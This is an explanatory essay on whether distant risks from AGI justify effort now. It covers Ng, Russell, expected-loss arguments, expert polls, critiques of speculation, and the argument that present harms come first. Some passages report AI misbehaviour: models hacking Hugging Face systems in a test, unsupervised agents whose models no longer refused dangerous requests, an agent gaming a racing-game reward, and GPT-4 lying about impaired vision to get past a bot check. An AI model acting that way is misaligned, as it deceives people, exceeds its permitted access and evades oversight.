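# Whether distant risks from artificial general intelligence justify attention now

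## The dispute and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect AGI, or the more capable systems that might follow it, to escape human control, which they think could cause human extinction. Others call this hype, or would leave the problem to later generations. Both camps include people who build AI for a living. They disagree partly about whether a danger that may be decades off, and may never arrive, should get money, labour and attention today.

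In February 2015, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, made the dismissive side's most repeated remark. He said in an interview with Splinter, *The case against killer robots*, that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Centuries from now, he said, people may be dying of pollution in a crowded Martian colony, but working on that today would not be productive. He thought evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years away, and he did not know how to work productively on something so distant. He was more worried about job losses. The computer scientist Stuart Russell replied in 2019, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, that when to start depends on both when the danger will arrive and how long a protection takes to prepare (its *lead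 time*), which is why nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on an asteroid due in 2069.

Ng's remark makes two claims, one about how distant the problem is and one about whether working on it now is useful, and either could be true without the other. Readers noticed this early. In the forum thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI is short for "unfriendly AI"), one commenter objected that Ng had dismissed nothing and had only said that he saw no productive way to work on the problem. Another answered that the comparison goes further, since work on Martian overpopulation would be absurd until several other things had happened. Ng's later wording fits the second reading better. By March 2016 he was using a shorter version about killer robots, which Higginbotham (2016), in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*, reported from a conference in San Francisco. That version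 omits the point about productive work and keeps only the absurdity.

Ng still holds his position, but he now argues from probability and motive, which a reply about lead time does not address. In September 2026 he called the extinction warnings "much more science fiction than science", according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. A month later he told an audience in New Delhi that technology does not work that way, and that companies spread the fear to win publicity, investors and rules against cheaper rivals, as NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026) reported.

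### AGI, superintelligence and existential risk

People who argue about AGI often mean different things by it. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, treat it as a family of related concepts. The charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines it by the ability to do most economically valuable work. Some surveys of researchers concern machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical person. Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the core cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult, without economic criteria or tests of motor skill. On their scale, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27 percent and its successor GPT-5 scored 57 percent. Forecasts can differ widely depending on the target chosen. In one large survey, the median date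 for machines that outperform humans at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for full automation of labour.

The same evidence can therefore support both the claim that AGI is here and the claim that it is decades away. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used five families of measurement to test the claim that current systems already count as AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. Only the family based on task performance supported the claim. Three others did not, and the economic one was inconclusive without data on how far AI had replaced workers. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so some of these results may have changed. Aguilera Briones does not expect better models to resolve the disagreement, because the definitions measure different things.

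A *timeline* is a forecast of when some level of capability will arrive, most usefully expressed as a probability distribution over years. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates that a timeline can refer to, even with one definition of AGI: when a system with the capability first exists, when people use it widely, and when it measurably changes the economy or the balance of power. A researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. American factories took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains across the sector, although software spreads much faster than dynamos did.

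*Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), the head of Microsoft AI, writes that AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes far beyond it. Definitions differ on how far. An Asia Times article by a signatory of the October 2025 call to stop superintelligence research requires systems to significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly from Google DeepMind, compares superintelligence with large organisations of humans, which is a higher bar than any single expert. *Transformative AI* is defined by its effects. It is AI capable enough to change civilisation, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress, whether or not it resembles a human mind.

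In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an *existential risk* as one whose bad outcome would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. Because the loss must be permanent, he excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, however horrible, since humanity could eventually recover from it. Extinction is the plainest case, but a permanent tyranny could also be an existential risk.

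### What "distant" can mean

Calling the danger from AGI "distant" may mean that it will come late, that it depends on capabilities nobody has built, that nobody knows whether it will come at all, or that it is remote from daily experience and hard to picture. People switch between these meanings without noticing, even though nobody would call a house fire distant just because it may never happen.

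Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found a similar tangle among researchers who study AI's effects on society. These researchers tend to sort themselves into a near-term and a long-term camp. Prunkl and Whittlestone argue that the two labels run together four separate choices:

- capabilities: current systems, or much more advanced ones
- impacts: immediate effects, or effects much further into the future
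- certainty: well-understood problems, or speculative ones
- extremity: harms of every size, or mainly the very large ones

Each of these is a matter of degree, and an author can switch between them inside a single definition. One guide to careers in AI policy defines near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is.

An AI capability and its effects can arrive at different times. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask whether injustices from algorithms already in use could leave inequalities that nobody can later reverse. In that case the capability exists now, but its impact could last for generations. Most of their own research is in this area, which they think others have neglected because they see the field as two camps. A capability that doesn't exist yet may also do harm soon, and it need not amount to AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems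 short of general intelligence under any definition could be dangerous in cyberattacks, biological research or persuasion. So even if AGI is a long way off, it doesn't follow that the first serious harm is too.

Remoteness from experience, which none of the four choices covers, is probably the worst guide of all. A Motherboard article on fears of superintelligence observed that a reader is more likely to die under a piece of furniture than in a terrorist attack, though only terrorism frightens people. The example shows that feelings are a poor measure of danger, but not whether people fear AI too much or too little, so a sceptic could use it just as well.

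Confusion over the word "distant" has sidetracked debates about AI risk. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, disputed Bostrom's warnings in 2016 by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. In Prunkl and Whittlestone's account, the two sides actually disagreed about how important the work was and about its *tractability*, meaning how much of a risk an extra unit of effort would remove. They read Ng's Mars remark the same way, as doubt that anyone can work productively on the effects of advanced AI.

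### Worry in proportion to the threat

Both sides appeal to what one can call the *proportionality principle*, that the concern or resources people give to a threat should match the size of the threat. This is a common form of argument. Arnauld and Nicole applied it to people who panic at thunder in *Logic*, a French textbook of 1662. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Port Royal Logic* (2014) ranks the book as the most influential logic text between Aristotle and 1900.) They wrote that lightning kills scarcely one person in two million, and that fear should be proportionate to both the greatness of a danger and its probability. They added that fearing lightning does nothing to keep it away. They also criticized a princess who heard that a falling roof had crushed some people and would then enter no house until someone had inspected the roofs, because she had considered the size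 of the harm but not its probability.

There are at least three different rules in this.

On the *probability reading*, the more likely a harm is, the more concern it deserves. The lightning example suggests this reading, and so does *Don't worry about superintelligence* by the philosopher Nicholas Agar. He grants that the probability of the threat is above zero but objects to letting fear of very improbable outcomes delay the benefits of AI.

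On the *expected-loss reading*, concern should track *expected loss*, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 lives has an expected loss of 100 lives, the same as a certain loss of 100. Arnauld and Nicole state this rule outright, and it is the one that makes a small chance of extinction look serious.

On the *averted-loss reading*, concern should depend on how much expected loss an extra unit of effort would remove. That amount is *p* × *L* × *f*, where *p* is the probability of the loss, *L* is its size and *f* is the fraction of the risk that the effort removes. Ng's 2015 remark, read charitably, implies that *f* is about zero. If that is right, the size of *L* is not a reason to start work.

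An invented example shows how far these can differ. A country has $10 million to spend and faces two threats over the next decade.

| | Flood | Pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 0.1% |
| Deaths if it happens | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Expected loss (deaths) | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of the risk that $10 million removes | 50% | 1% |
| Expected deaths averted | 50 | 10 |

The flood is a hundred times as likely as the pandemic, but the pandemic's expected loss is ten times as large. Spending on the flood averts five times as much loss as spending on the pandemic, because flood walls work well and the pandemic money barely reduces the risk. That last comparison depends on the guess about tractability, so two people could agree on every probability in the table and still disagree about the budget. If $10 million removed 5 percent of the pandemic risk, the two would tie at 50 deaths averted,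 and at 10 percent the pandemic would lead with 100.

Even the better of the two options may not be the best use of the money. *Opportunity cost* is the value of the best other use of the same money, labour or attention. If spending $10 million on routine vaccination would save 80 lives, the table's figures imply that the country should pay for vaccines before flood walls or pandemic work.

Arnauld and Nicole saw that the arithmetic fails for infinite harms. A small harm that is likely enough can outweigh any finite harm, however large, but an infinite harm outweighs everything else at any probability. They ended their book by applying this to the loss of eternal life. Human extinction is not infinite in their sense, but it is large enough to dominate a comparison like the one above even at a very small probability. Much therefore depends on whether anyone can estimate that probability.

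"Worry" can also mean several things: an emotion, a share of public attention, or spending. An engineer can spend a whole career on dam safety without feeling anxious. According to a commenter's summary in the 2015 forum thread, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thought that people should talk about the risk but not yet act on it, which is attention without spending. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, an undated answer on the website Quora, Ng said that fear of killer AI was already leading policymakers to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", which is an argument about the opportunity cost of spending. His complaint to Stanford Graduate School of Business in 2017, that the hype about evil AI served to whitewash job displacement, is about attention. In New Delhi in 2026 he said that there was important engineering work to do on controlling AI systems, so he supports some of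 the spending as long as it comes without the fear.

There are three competing views. Ng holds that the danger is too remote or too speculative to deserve work now. A second view gives priority to *present harms*, the harms AI systems already cause, such as discrimination, fraud and job loss. People who hold this view often add the *distraction argument*, that talk of existential risk takes attention or resources from these harms. The researcher Kate Crawford made this argument in 2016. People with quite different aims have since used the same word. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes a White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, who called the notion of imminent AGI a distraction, and places him in a camp that fears overregulation of AI. Russell holds the third view, that preparation must start early because nobody knows how long it will take. People who hold these views disagree about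 how far off the danger is, how much effort a risk of a given size justifies, whether the probabilities can be trusted, and what would be lost by taking precautions.

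## The view that the danger is too remote or speculative

People give several independent reasons for not working on AGI's dangers now, so a good reply to one often leaves the others unanswered. Some think that superintelligence is centuries away or impossible. Ng originally argued that nobody can do useful work on the problem yet, even if it turns out to be real. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected to reasoning from a mere possibility to an emergency. Many critics of the AI industry think that the story of a world-ending machine mainly helps the companies that tell it.

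*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, notes that hardly any scholarly publications rigorously make the sceptical case against people like Bostrom and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his part in developing AI.

### Far off, impossible or too early to work on

Sotala and Yampolskiy's *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015) collected the arguments for doing nothing about AGI. The computer scientist Gordon Moore and the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker were among those who thought AGI was remote. People who held this view typically argued that researchers had made great progress on narrow tasks but were still very far from understanding how to build a general intelligence.

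Others went further and argued that superintelligence is impossible. McDermott pointed out that nobody has a good example of an algorithm that people could go on improving indefinitely. Deutsch argued that human minds are already universal reasoners, so computers could at best speed up the experiments that test theories. Heylighen thought that a single computer would always lose to the combined intelligence of a society.

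These impossibility arguments are weaker than they look, because a system could be dangerous without being able to improve forever. A machine that greatly outperformed every human expert and then stopped improving would still be superintelligent. Heylighen's argument may even support the opposite conclusion, since Sotala and Yampolskiy note that AGI software would be cheap to copy, and a million cooperating copies would also be a society. The claim that AGI is possible but remote depends on evidence about the pace of progress, and much of that evidence has changed since 2015.

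Etzioni had a different doubt, that the popular dystopian vision "equates intelligence with autonomy", as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015). A chess program can beat every human player and still do nothing but play chess. The distinction is sound, but it is less comforting than it was in 2015, because companies now deliberately build autonomy into their products. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that, during an internal security test, two of its models had broken into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026). That can be worrying even if the models had no wills of their own.

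Ng's claim about productive work could hold even if AGI were only 20 years away. Posner argued more mildly that dedicated efforts could wait but that people should gather information in the meantime. Another argument for waiting is that later work will be more effective because it can fit the systems researchers actually build. Sotala and Yampolskiy accept that doing nothing could be reasonable if near-term AGI seemed extremely unlikely, if it were too early for any proposal to reduce the risk, or if the proposals cost too much.

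They doubt that AGI is unlikely enough to ignore, and compare it with asteroid impacts. Under some models, an impact that threatens civilisation could occur as often as once every 100,000 years. Even at that rate, the chance is just under 0.1 percent per century, yet people generally consider the subject worth studying. The comparison is a fair answer to someone who finds AGI too improbable to think about, but a poor one to Ng, who complained that he knew of nothing to do about AI comparable to the way astronomers look for asteroids.

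### The poll of 2016

Etzioni and his critics both claimed the support of experts. In March 2016 the main professional association of AI researchers, the AAAI, sent a single question on Etzioni's behalf to 193 of its Fellows, whom it honours for sustained contributions to the field. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies:

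| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| Within a decade | 0% |
| Between 10 and 25 years from then | 7.5% |
| Later than that | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

According to his opponents, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, and inferred from a poll that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Dafoe and Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the poll had not asked about threats. Russell had himself answered "more than 25 years" but was still worried. So was Bostrom, who thought that the experts in his own surveys gave too little weight to late dates.

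Dafoe and Russell preferred Bostrom's survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, which included a question about outcomes. More than half of the respondents saw at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be either bad for humanity on balance or an existential catastrophe.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what the poll can show. Its longest category groups a researcher who expected superintelligence in 2045 with one who expected it in the year 3000, so the result doesn't show whether the problem will face today's children or remote descendants. But they overreached when they suggested that the headline could just as easily have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, since experts can expect it without thinking it inevitable. The 15 percent figure also needs care, because it combines outcomes that are merely bad on balance with catastrophe.

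Etzioni had also complained that gloomy predictions often leave out the benefits of AI, such as fewer medical errors and car accidents. Dafoe and Russell replied that nobody accuses a nuclear engineer who studies meltdowns of forgetting about cheap electricity. They also warned about confident experts, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 called the idea of extracting energy from atoms "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that an eminent scientist can be badly wrong about what is possible, but not how often that happens, and people tend to remember the cases in which it did.

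In a reply that November, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and left the rest of the disagreement to be settled over time.

### Nordmann and Roache on speculation

Nordmann's argument does not depend on a forecast. *If and Then* (Nordmann, 2007) is mainly about nanotechnology and plans to enhance human beings, though machine intelligence is among its examples. Nordmann describes a kind of statement that begins with a possible technology, goes on to treat that possibility as a fact, and ends with a consequence that demands attention now.

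His clearest example is immortality. One can fairly say that if people ever conquered ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. Without the "if", this becomes the claim that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder, however remote its success. A similar mistake about AI would begin with "if a machine became superintelligent, it might escape human control" and end with "we must decide now how to control superintelligence".

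Nordmann thinks that people lose the "if" in several ways, and that extrapolation is the most seductive. In 2002, patients could send 2 bits a minute to a computer through a brain interface. Four years later they could send 40, or about five letters. According to the draft minutes of one workshop, a similar rate of progress might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. Nordmann (2008) criticized this projection in *Singular Simplicity*, a later essay on the *singularity*, the idea that accelerating technology will end in self-perfecting machines and a transformed human existence. Nordmann explained that patients had to concentrate hard to send each bit. Removing that limit would take far more knowledge of how thoughts relate to processes in the brain, and the rising bit rate did not guarantee that anyone would gain that knowledge.

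Nordmann also complains that speculators shift the burden of proof. He says people who warn about global warming have to produce evidence that it is real, while people who warn about an imagined technology ask doubters to show that it can't happen. His example is a 2006 passage in which Bostrom wrote that assuming AI to be impossible, or thousands of years off, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, and concluded that it was important to consider intelligent machines arriving within 50 years. Nordmann accuses him of inferring equal probability from a lack of certainty. Bostrom's wording is open to that charge, but his conclusion holds even if the probability is much lower than even, as long as it is too large to ignore.

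Nordmann thinks this matters because ethical concern is a scarce resource. While ethicists debate mind-reading machines, they neglect deep-brain stimulation, a treatment for tremors and depression that already alters patients' movement and mood as soon as it is switched on. He also argues that questions about enhanced humans are unintelligible, because nobody has a standpoint from which to judge whether a redesigned species would be better than ours.

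He accepts that philosophers may use thought experiments about evil demons and brains in vats to learn about human values, so long as they do not believe in them. He also accepts some concern about the future. With global warming, he says, people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible and then looked for ways to slow it, without calling for an ethics of life under water.

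The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in the same journal in 2008. She argued that a rule against unacceptably speculative scenarios would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important projects in ethics. She called the issue of speculation a red herring. In her view, ethicists and scientists should put their effort where it protects or creates the most value, whether or not the problem is current or likely. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis recommends preparing for a highly unlikely outcome if the harm would be severe enough, so a rule that admits only credible threats would exclude some risks worth preparing for.

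Roache seems right that likelihood alone can't decide what deserves attention. The probability reading of the proportionality principle relies on likelihood alone, so it ignores how large the harm is. Nordmann's point about unintelligible questions also doesn't apply to extinction as it does to enhancement. We may be unable to say whether a crowd of Gandhis would be an improvement on the present population, but anyone can judge the death of everybody by the values people hold today.

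Nordmann's rule about the "if" still holds. Anyone who argues from a possible catastrophe must account for its probability in the conclusion and give some evidence for it. "AGI could kill everyone, so we must act" omits the probability, which is needed along with the size of the loss to calculate an expected loss. His point about scarcity also holds, but only as a reminder that attention given to speculation is unavailable for other problems, because he does not measure how much attention speculation takes from them.

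Nordmann also held that an extrapolation can be recognised as reasonable if it underpins research that somebody is already funding, and he urged ethicists to question the visions behind such research. Superintelligence has met that test at least since large companies began to pursue it openly, so the test now counts against dismissing AI as too speculative.

An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School supports a workable position between Nordmann and Roache. It holds that idealised examples of a technology can yield theoretical knowledge but no practical recommendations, so the more speculative a technology's features are, the more theoretical the inquiry should stay. By that rule, the recorded behaviour of an existing AI system may be a good basis for detailed regulation, but a guess about how a superintelligence would think is not. Theoretical work can still be useful. *Dirty Hands,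 Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* draws on the history of environmental ethics to argue that speculation lets people raise questions that would otherwise go unasked.

### The controversy of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote on X that Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He said the people building AI earnestly believed that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The post had more than 150 million views within two days, according to Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*.

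Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, publicly agreed. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at above 10 percent, and said that the company did not yet have a plan for solving superintelligence *alignment*, the problem of getting such systems to do what people intend. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* also quotes him as saying that the risk from present models was low, a qualification that many alarmed reactions left out. He was worried about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which then design better ones still, so his estimate was about systems that nobody had built.

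Critics first pointed out how little Coxon had disclosed. Forlini complained that he named no project that anyone could shut down and produced no document showing that managers had ignored a warning. She quotes another journalist, Ian Krietzberg, who said that Coxon was not blowing the whistle on either company because he had revealed nothing about their practices that was not already public. Coxon's testimony about his colleagues' beliefs is evidence of what they believe, but only indirect evidence of whether they are right.

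Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligence or whether it is possible. If it is possible, he thinks many key innovations are still missing, and that scaling up large language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will not be nearly enough. He regards recursive self-improvement as a trope from the 1960s that lets people discuss science fiction without engaging with technical detail.

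Newport does engage with the detail of existing systems. As Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, explains, an AI agent is an ordinary program that asks a language model what to do next, carries out the answer and repeats. Millions of software developers use such agents without serious trouble. He thinks that the agents behind the summer's break-ins differed in four respects:

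- they had hacking tools
- the underlying model no longer refused dangerous requests
- the program placed few or no limits on what it would carry out
- it ran for long periods, sometimes days, without supervision

Companies could stop building agents like that, he argues, at almost no cost to their revenue.

This explains well how the break-ins happened, but it is a weaker reason to think that superintelligence is out of reach, because a loop of this kind can do whatever the model inside it can suggest, and the models keep improving. Not knowing how to build something is also less reassuring in AI than in bridge-building. Developers train AI systems and then find out what they can do, so they have often had a capability before they could explain it. AI systems already do a growing share of the research at leading companies, so self-improvement can be measured, at least in part.

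Newport expects "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk", but he still wants somebody to intervene. He compares the hacking experiments to putting untested self-driving cars on a motorway. Someone can dismiss superintelligence as fantasy and still want tighter control of the companies trying to build it.

The science writer Philip Ball argued in Prospect against trusting insiders. He was dismayed that journalists had barely questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, because they assumed that the people who make a technology must know best. Ball thinks the industry has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions no one else can understand, and has come to believe it. He considers AGI an arbitrary notion, a "grab-bag" of abilities that happen to be measurable and commercially useful, with empathy left out. He is impressed instead by specialised systems such as AlphaFold2,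 which predicts the shapes of proteins.

Ball has a point about expertise. Knowing how to train a language model does not qualify anyone to predict how governments, armies or markets would respond to it, and a forecast of human extinction depends on all of those. Nordmann similarly wrote in 2008 that specialists on large joint projects have to take one another's claims on trust and have little incentive to challenge the outrageous ones. But outsiders can't see unreleased systems or internal test results. Ball also says that the real objection to the warnings concerns their framing, not numbers or probabilities. He therefore doesn't address whether Hubinger's 10 percent should be 1 percent, or one in a million, which readers would need to know to make any decision.

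### Who gains from the warnings

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) makes an academic version of Ng's charge that companies spread fear for commercial reasons. It starts from the sociologist Stanley Cohen's account of a *moral panic*, in which the media typically exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn a marginal group as a threat to society, and the controls that follow outlast the fear. Luccioni and LaCroix think AI reverses this pattern, because the heads and investors of the leading companies spread the alarm themselves, and its target is an imaginary, hyper-capable version of their own products. In their view, saying that a technology could destroy civilisation presents it as powerful and inevitable, and therefore valuable. They add that protesters who treat "AI" as one autonomous thing unintentionally help the companies.

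A witness's stake in a claim is a reason to distrust the witness, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. Locksmiths profit from the fear of burglary, for example, but burglaries do happen. When the stake is known, the testimony no longer counts as evidence, and the claim has to be judged by the reasons for it.

If commercial interest explained the warnings, they should come mainly from people who stand to gain. Coxon, as Forlini notes, gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned, as the company's stock-market flotation approached. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Dafoe and Russell list Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener among those who pointed to the risk, which both men did long before there was an industry to promote. Commercial interest may explain why some executives repeat the warnings and why the press listens, but it does not explain where the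 warnings came from.

People can leave a company and keep its assumptions, though, and sceptics disagree about whether the companies' warnings are sincere. Newport, in *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, finds it strange that AI companies solemnly describe the harm their models will do, when Steve Jobs introduced the iPhone to thunderous applause. But the more he has talked to people connected with the companies, the more he has come to think that they are sincere, and that futurist ideas drive their irresponsible behaviour more than marketing does. If so, the charge of cynicism fails, but the number of worried employees is still weaker evidence of danger than it looks. People who already expect superintelligence are probably more likely to join a company that is trying to build it, so many of these employees may have been worried when they applied.

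Another weakness of the argument from motive is that almost any behaviour seems to fit it. Ng thinks the companies want rules that would burden cheaper rivals. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) holds that the hype consolidates control and reinforces calls for *unregulated* progress. A company could want strict rules for others and freedom for itself, but then neither supporting nor opposing regulation would count against the theory.

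Requests to slow down are the hardest warnings to explain as a sales pitch. Coxon suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving AI models, which would hurt the companies he had worked for. In July 2026 two of Anthropic's founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", as Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* reports. The statement said that society may need the option of buying time to deal with emerging risks, and that competition makes it hard for any company to slow down alone. A cynic can reply that an agreed slowdown protects whoever is ahead, and that signing a statement requires no sacrifice. Both points are reasonable, but they are very different from the original claim that the warnings are a sales pitch.

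Sceptics have interests too. Nick Clegg, while he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserve people's full attention and doubted the more futuristic predictions, a view that suits a company that builds AI. Seth Baum's 2018 article *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*, raises the general possibility that scepticism can serve political ends. But motives can't settle whether the danger deserves attention now, because both sides have them.

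### A real risk that can mostly wait

Some people accept most of the argument for danger and still think that little of today's effort should go to it. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) is a careful statement of this position. (Meta gives the Brookings Institution unrestricted funding, so a strict believer in the argument from motive would have to discount it.)

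The article treats alignment as a serious unsolved problem. An AI agent trained to collect points in a racing game learned to go round in circles collecting them without finishing the race. GPT-4, told to hire a human to get past a test that screens out bots, pretended to be a person with impaired vision. Failures like these stay limited while the systems are narrow, but they could be extremely dangerous in a generally intelligent system, because it might resist correction in order to reach a badly specified goal.

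Brookings recommends that policymakers and researchers spend most of their time on more urgent problems, and it welcomes governments' shift away from existential risk by the 2025 Paris summit. It supports continuing ordinary work on misbehaving models, partly because that work may yield clues about the larger danger. This argument about priorities depends on there being "plenty of time", and it could hold even if the risk is real and large.

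The article supports that premise with a 2025 AAAI report in which 76 percent of 475 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence. But the question was only about scaling, so a researcher could give that answer and still expect AGI soon from a different approach, or from current approaches combined with new methods.

In July 2025 Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a normal human technician. Agents now do such research at the leading companies, and Hubinger wrote in September 2026 that recursive self-improvement was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. This removes one of the main reasons Brookings gave for thinking that superintelligence was remote, though it does not prove that superintelligence is near.

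The recommendation was always conditional, since Brookings says that protective measures will become necessary as AI moves towards general intelligence. By its own reasoning, the share of effort should rise as the evidence that the danger is remote weakens. But it names no capability or date at which that should happen, so a policymaker who follows the advice to wait cannot tell when to stop.

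## The view that present harms come first

Brookings puts today's problems first because it expects there to be plenty of time to address the distant risks. Others would put today's problems first even if time were short. They argue that AI already harms identifiable people and that governments could reduce that harm now. They add that a society that can't manage current AI is unlikely to manage more powerful systems.

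In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), Lazar, Howard and Narayanan responded to a May 2023 statement, signed by leading AI scientists and executives, that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. They did not deny the risk, but wrote that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They argued that if the executives who signed thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres. They inferred that most signatories expected runaway AI only after a scientific advance that nobody can predict. They also argued that a person using AI recklessly or maliciously could do whatever people fear from a rogue machine, and much sooner. Finally, they asked why anyone should trust society to control future AI if it won't do the hard work of dealing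 with the AI it already has.

The inference about the signatories is shaky. An executive may think the danger is near and carry on anyway, believing that a rival would otherwise take over the work. Some researchers now say openly that the danger could come within a decade, as Hubinger did in September 2026. That weakens the argument from urgency but leaves open the question about trust, which doesn't depend on a date.

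The best-known statement of the view is Nature's editorial of June 2023, *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The journal complained that the spectre of an all-powerful machine makes countries race to build it, which brings technology companies investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also complained that a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominated the conversation. It wanted governments to invite researchers who study AI's harms, and people from the communities most at risk, to consultations such as that autumn's summit in Britain. Marginal Revolution's *Nature on AGI risk* (2023) quotes that passage wearily and objects that the editorial dismissed the danger from AGI without engaging with it. *Nature and the machines*, a longer reply, says the journal failed to consider what harm its advice would do if it were wrong. Both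 objections seem fair, but neither answers the point about who gets invited, which would hold even if the danger were real.

Branko Marcetic restated the view during the controversy of September 2026, in Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here*. He does not ask anyone to stop worrying about superintelligence. His main example, taken from CNN, is an American military analyst who used a chatbot in the spring of 2026 to write a report on a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot invented a cargo of parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The US military prepared to board the ship, and aircraft had taken off before officials looked into the report and called off the operation. Marcetic also blames misplaced trust in Maven, Palantir's targeting tool, for part of the chain of decisions that led to the deaths of scores of Iranian schoolgirls. He argues that these systems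 are dangerous because they make mistakes and people believe them, which does not require superhuman intelligence.

Less visible harms have been documented for longer. Karthikeyan and Boudourides (2026), in *The Algorithmic Blind Spot*, cite COMPAS, a program that rates the risk posed by criminal defendants. ProPublica journalists found that it disproportionately misclassified Black defendants as high risk and underestimated the risk from white defendants. Amazon abandoned a recruiting program that, after being trained on past hiring data, marked down applicants from women's colleges.

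For harms like these, the *p* in *p* × *L* × *f* is 1 because they are already happening. The claim that governments can reduce them now is a claim about *f*, and it needs more support than it usually gets. Karthikeyan and Boudourides point out that no program can satisfy all the common mathematical definitions of fairness at once, and they conclude that technical fixes alone will not remove bias. Many present harms can surely be reduced, but people who put present harms first seldom say by how much or at what cost. Comparing this work with anything else requires both figures.

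The argument from practice is plausible up to a point. A regulator that learns to audit hiring software acquires staff, legal powers and habits that it would also need for more dangerous systems. But skill at managing one kind of risk does not always carry over to another. A country with safe roads may still be bad at avoiding wars. Lazar and his co-authors want institutions that reduce existing risks and can also take on new ones, with concrete precautions against harms that have not yet appeared. So their argument supports addressing present harms first more than it supports neglecting distant risks.

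### The distraction argument

Many people who hold this view also argue that attention to distant risks distracts from present harms. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, the British House of Lords has said that apocalyptic fears are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though it did not rule out catastrophe. *AI and the falling sky* argues that existential risk grabs headlines and so diverts attention from sharing AI's risks and benefits fairly. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) adds that the public may come to accept present harms as necessary to avert an apocalypse.

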